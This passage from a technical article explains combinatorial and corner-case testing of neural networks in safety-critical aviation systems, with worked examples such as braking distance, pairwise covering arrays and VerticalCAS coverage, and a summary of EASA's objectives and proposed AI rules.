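5. Remove impossible combinations, or move them to the tests of the input checks. Use at most one out-of-range value per test, because a range check that rejects it will also keep the other values from reaching the network.
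6. Choose how many inputs to vary together.
7. Run the tests, with boundary values first and extreme values second, as Sarkar advises. When a test fails, return its inputs to their nominal values one at a time to find the smallest combination that still fails.
8. Use each failure to improve the training data, the stated limits or a runtime guard (code that checks inputs while the system is in use).

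If a value that fails on its own appears in a fifth of the tests in step 3, those tests may all fail for a reason the tester already knows. It is better to fix that fault first or put the value in a separate batch.

The braking-distance network is a good example of why passing edge tests are not enough. Suppose its output limit is 120 metres, its nominal speed is 80 km/h, and friction between tyre and road ranges down to 0.3, with a nominal value of 0.7. The physics formula gives these distances:

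| Speed | Friction | Distance | Share of the 120 m limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 km/h | 0.7 | 36 m | 30% |
| 130 km/h | 0.7 | 95 m | 79% |
| 80 km/h | 0.3 | 84 m | 70% |
| 130 km/h | 0.3 | 222 m | 185% |

Both edge tests pass, and neither reaches the 80% threshold. In the corner, the correct answer exceeds the output limit, so the range check will reject a nearly correct output of 220 metres and accept a dangerously low one of 118 metres. The fault is in the specification, and the developers have to raise the output limit or exclude high speeds on slippery roads from the ODD.

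More often the network is wrong. Developers can then add examples near the failing combination and retrain, but EASA notes that doing so may invalidate the test data and require a new, independent set. The retrained network may also behave differently at limits where it passed before, so the tester has to return to step 1.

A guard can be a simple rule. For the network h, rejecting inputs with x + y above 1.9 would prevent every output over 0.3. Separate range checks on x and y would have to reject many harmless inputs to do the same.

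Parts of this procedure are documented practice. ISO/IEC's 2020 report on testing AI covers combinatorial testing, and Stefani and colleagues describe how to remove impossible combinations. EASA expects developers to correct or extend their data when verification reveals shortcomings, and Galibert and colleagues recommend using a trained model's behaviour to adjust the data set. Pias and colleagues, among others, have proposed guards.

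The link between edge tests and corner-case tests is an inference. No published standard appears to include instructions to repair preprocessing before combining inputs, to choose values by their edge-test margins or to keep the limits that passed. These steps follow from how the methods work, and h shows that dropping the limits that passed can hide a fault. Nobody seems to have measured whether choosing values by margin finds more faults than choosing them at random.

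### Pairwise covering arrays

Suppose the braking-distance network has four inputs: speed, friction, downhill slope and load. With five values of each, there are 5⁴ = 625 combinations. A pairwise covering array is a shorter list of tests in which every value of each input appears at least once with every value of each other input. For this network, 25 tests are enough.

Number each input's values from 1 to 5, for the minimum, just above the minimum, nominal, just below the maximum and the maximum. Each cell below is one test. The row gives the speed, the column gives the friction, and the two numbers in the cell give the slope and the load:

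| | Friction 1 | Friction 2 | Friction 3 | Friction 4 | Friction 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Speed 1** | 1, 1 | 2, 3 | 3, 5 | 4, 2 | 5, 4 |
| **Speed 2** | 2, 2 | 3, 4 | 4, 1 | 5, 3 | 1, 5 |
| **Speed 3** | 3, 3 | 4, 5 | 5, 2 | 1, 4 | 2, 1 |
| **Speed 4** | 4, 4 | 5, 1 | 1, 3 | 2, 5 | 3, 2 |
| **Speed 5** | 5, 5 | 1, 2 | 2, 4 | 3, 1 | 4, 3 |

The slope goes up by one and the load by two with each column to the right. Both go up by one with each row down. The numbering starts again at 1 after 5.

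Four inputs with five values each form six pairs. The six pairs have 25 combinations of values each, or 150 in total. Each test covers six of these combinations, so covering them all takes at least 25 tests. If speed has five values but the other inputs have three, 15 tests are enough. The saving grows with the number of inputs. For 20 inputs with five values each, a pairwise array needs a few dozen tests, compared with about 10¹⁴ for every combination.

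Pairwise testing can miss any fault that depends on particular values of three or more inputs. The 25 tests cover only 100 of the 500 combinations of values for three inputs. The first cell of the bottom row includes the worst case for braking, which has the highest speed, lowest friction, steepest slope and heaviest load. But this is luck, because the same array would have left that case out if the tester had numbered friction from highest to lowest.

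A four-input version of h, ReLU(w + x + y + z − 3.6), shows the gap. With inputs ranging from 0 to 1 and test values of 0, 0.01, 0.5, 0.99 and 1, it outputs 0 on all 25 tests, but it outputs 0.4 when every input is 1.

Covering every combination of values for three inputs takes 125 tests, and covering all four inputs takes 625. A smaller supplement is to test every combination of the inputs' minimums and maximums, which adds at most 16 tests for four inputs. For 20 inputs it would add about a million, so the tester would have to choose a few, perhaps by asking which extreme of each input makes the task hardest.

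A tester who deletes a test because its speed and slope cannot occur together also loses coverage of the other five pairs in that test. It is better to give the array generator a list of forbidden pairs so that it can cover the remaining pairs in other tests.

### Combinatorial testing of machine-learning models

Pairwise testing assumes that most failures come from interactions between only a few factors. *TestifAI* (2026), a paper on testing combinations of image and other input changes, states this explicitly. Like the critical fault assumption behind edge tests, the assumption may not hold for a network, as the four-input version of h shows.

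Researchers have applied the idea to deep learning in several ways, and some of them do not combine input values at all. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes three methods:

| Method | What it combines | How it is used |
|---|---|---|
| DeepCT | Activations of neurons | Generates inputs until it has covered the chosen combinations or runs out of resources |
| LV-CIT | Labels, such as "dog" and "bicycle" | Tests classifiers that can give one image several labels |
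| CIT4DNN | Regions of a generative model's latent space | Produces images with varied combinations of features |

Only CIT4DNN is close to corner-case testing, since unusual regions of the latent space can correspond to unusual images. DeepCT can be slow on large models because the number of neuron combinations grows quickly. As with other neuron-coverage measures, more coverage does not reliably mean more faults found. *TestifAI* criticises earlier combinatorial methods for aiming at coverage and variety without predicting how interactions affect a model's behaviour.

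The choice of factors affects how many tests pairwise coverage requires. *M$^3$-Test* (2026) tests models that answer questions about images by combining changes to the image with changes to the question. Suppose there are five kinds of change to each, at four strengths. If the tester treats "image version" and "question version" as two factors with 20 values each, pairwise coverage requires all 400 combinations. If kind and strength are separate factors, there are four factors with at most five values each, and 25 tests are enough.

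Both test sets achieve full pairwise coverage, but only the 400 tests are guaranteed to combine severe blur with severe spelling mistakes. The 25 tests include blur with spelling mistakes at some strength, and some severe image change with some severe question change, but perhaps not in the same test. A claim of "100% pairwise coverage" therefore means little without a list of the factors.

*M$^3$-Test* also judges a shorter list of combinations by running the complete set once, then checking which failures the shorter list finds and which remain among the requests that passed it. It counts only requests that the model answered correctly before any change, so the combination is a plausible cause of the failure. A tester can do the same on a small network before trusting a pairwise array on a larger one.

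### Coverage of VerticalCAS combinations

Testers can use physical reasoning, instead of an array, to reduce the number of combinations. For VerticalCAS, Stefani and colleagues divided the ranges of the four inputs into bins. Together with the nine possible pieces of previous advice, these bins produce 55,296,000 combinations.

The team first treated the nine pieces of previous advice as one, because they keep new advice consistent over time but do not describe the positions of the aircraft. The team also fixed the intruder's vertical rate, since the intruder always flew level in their simulations. These two changes left 192,000 combinations.

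They then applied two physical constraints. The first limited the altitude difference to h_max, the largest difference that can still become dangerous in the time left. The second removed encounters in which the aircraft are already moving apart vertically, for example because the pilot's own aircraft is below the intruder and descending. Together, the constraints cut the number of combinations by 60.2%, to 76,416.

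The existing simulations covered 2,001 of these, or 2.6%. Before the team applied the constraints, the simulations had covered 6,455 of the 192,000 combinations, so the constraints excluded more than two-thirds of those covered. The low coverage isn't evidence against VerticalCAS, because nobody designed the simulations to cover every combination. The useful result is the list of 74,415 missing combinations, which developers can turn into new scenarios.

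The first simplification is hard to defend when the goal is to test the networks themselves. VerticalCAS has a separate network for each piece of previous advice, so a combination can count as covered after a single encounter even though eight of the nine networks have never received it. Covering the 76,416 combinations for each network would take 687,744 tests. At 46 microseconds per input, running these directly on the networks would take about 32 seconds, and even the original 55 million combinations would take only about 42 minutes. The reduction is more useful for flight simulations, which take far longer to run.

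A bin also counts as covered after a single test anywhere inside it. Stefani and colleagues stress that coverage shows only that a region has been tested, and the network may still behave wrongly there. They cite a model from software reliability in which a test reveals a fault only if it runs the faulty part, disturbs the program's state and the disturbance reaches the output. The edge tests of h ran its only unit, but the ReLU kept the effect from reaching the output.

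### Covering every combination or sampling by expected use

A criterion that requires every combination gives the same weight to an encounter that happens once in a million flights as to one that happens every day. Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that this may misdirect testing effort. They contrast the criterion with RELAI, a method by Cotroneo and colleagues that samples tests according to how often each kind of input occurs in use, known as the operational profile.

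A tester who samples inputs in proportion to their expected use can estimate a failure rate. If 3,000 such tests produce no failures, the tester can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 uses will fail. Testing every combination once does not support this estimate, because the combinations are not tested in the proportions in which they occur in real use.

However, these samples rarely reach the corners. If two independent inputs are each extreme 1% of the time, both are extreme in 1 of 10,000 uses, and 3,000 tests have only a 26% chance of including such a case. For three inputs, the chance is 0.3%. Real inputs often depend on each other, though. Heavy rain reduces both friction and visibility, so low friction and poor visibility occur together much more often than they would if they were independent.

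EASA asks for both properties. The data have to be complete, meaning that they cover the ODD, and representative, meaning that they follow the expected distribution. In a later paper, Stefani and colleagues recommend checking representativeness first, because any data added to correct the distribution also change which combinations are covered. They measure the mismatch for each parameter with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

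D = Σ P(x) · log(P(x) / Q(x))

where P is the expected share of values in each bin and Q is the share in the data. They propose to call a result below 0.05 "excellent" and one from 0.05 to 0.15 "good".

This measure is not very sensitive to missing extremes. Suppose extreme values should make up 1% of an input's values but make up only 0.1% of the data. With two bins, ordinary and extreme, D is 0.014, which counts as excellent. If the data contain no extreme values, the method assigns the empty bin a small floor, and D is about 0.08, which still counts as good. The ranges are the team's suggestions, not regulatory limits, but a good score does not justify skipping corner-case tests.

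As a compromise, testers can leave out extremely unlikely combinations. Stefani and colleagues allow this only if the certification authority accepts it, and warn that a statistical association in the data may not reflect a real dependency. For a system whose failure could kill people, it seems better to cover the combinations first, then sample inputs according to expected use to estimate how often the system will fail. A film recommender could reasonably rely on sampling alone.

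### What EASA asks for

The second issue of EASA's concept paper, published in 2024, sets out four objectives that explicitly involve edge and corner cases. LM-12 and LM-13 apply to the trained model, and IMP-09 and IMP-10 make similar demands of the version that runs on the target hardware. Under objective LM-12, the developer has to verify that the trained model is stable throughout its ODD. EASA defines stability as

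‖x′ − x‖ < δ ⇒ ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ < ε

which means that a change to the input smaller than δ changes the output by less than ε. The changes should resemble those expected in operation, such as sensor noise. The tests should include nominal cases, edge cases, corner cases and singular points, where a function is undefined or stops behaving smoothly. The formula for τ has a singular point where the closing speed is zero.

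For LM-12, the tester needs the output at a corner and the outputs for slightly different inputs. A stable output can still be wrong. Near (1, 1), changing both inputs of h by 0.01 changes its output by only 0.02, so h is stable there even though it breaks its limit.

Objective LM-13 concerns robustness in adverse conditions. It again includes singular points, edge cases and corner cases within the ODD, with snow and fog as examples for cameras, and adds out-of-distribution and adversarial cases. EASA considered formal methods promising but limited to local evaluations. Newer proofs have since gone beyond that limit for networks with only a few inputs.

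Christensen and colleagues argue that running their collision-avoidance networks on every point of the discretised ODD covers all its edge and corner cases. This is strong evidence for the grid points, but the inputs between them still need tests or a proof. LM-13 also requires tests on inputs from outside the training distribution.

Two further objectives, LM-16 and IMP-12, include evaluating performance across all pairs of ODD parameters, which is much less demanding than covering every combination. With the bins that Stefani and colleagues chose for the four continuous inputs of VerticalCAS, there are 17,264 pairs of bins but 6,144,000 full combinations. But EASA does not say how finely to divide the parameters, and a developer who used only three bins for each of these inputs would have 54 pairs to cover.

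EASA uses the term "infeasible corner case" for one that is not part of the intended function and is therefore outside the ODD. The name is misleading because the situation may still occur. For example, a landing aid might be designed for snow and for night landings but not for snow at night. Both parameters are within their ranges, so the input is not an outlier and separate range checks will accept it. The developers need a guard for the combination, and the tester has to check that it works.

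### The status of EASA's rules

EASA may refer to the concept paper in individual certification projects, and it is developing general rules. It published its first proposed rules on AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, according to its *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)*. EASA describes them as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act.

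EASA's first AI proposal sets general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that the public would have three months to comment. Comments closed in March, and EASA had not yet responded to them by September 2026, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal, also not yet released by then, will apply the standards to individual areas of aviation.

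In June 2026, EASA also released a proposed third issue of the concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and "advanced automation", in which a person may be remote or absent during operation (EASA, 2026). *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* lists the stability objective under a new number, SU-LM-12, and quotes the same requirement to cover the whole ODD. Developers who plan corner-case tests now can reasonably work to the 2024 objectives, but should record which issue they used, since neither the proposed rules nor the third issue was final when the consultations closed.
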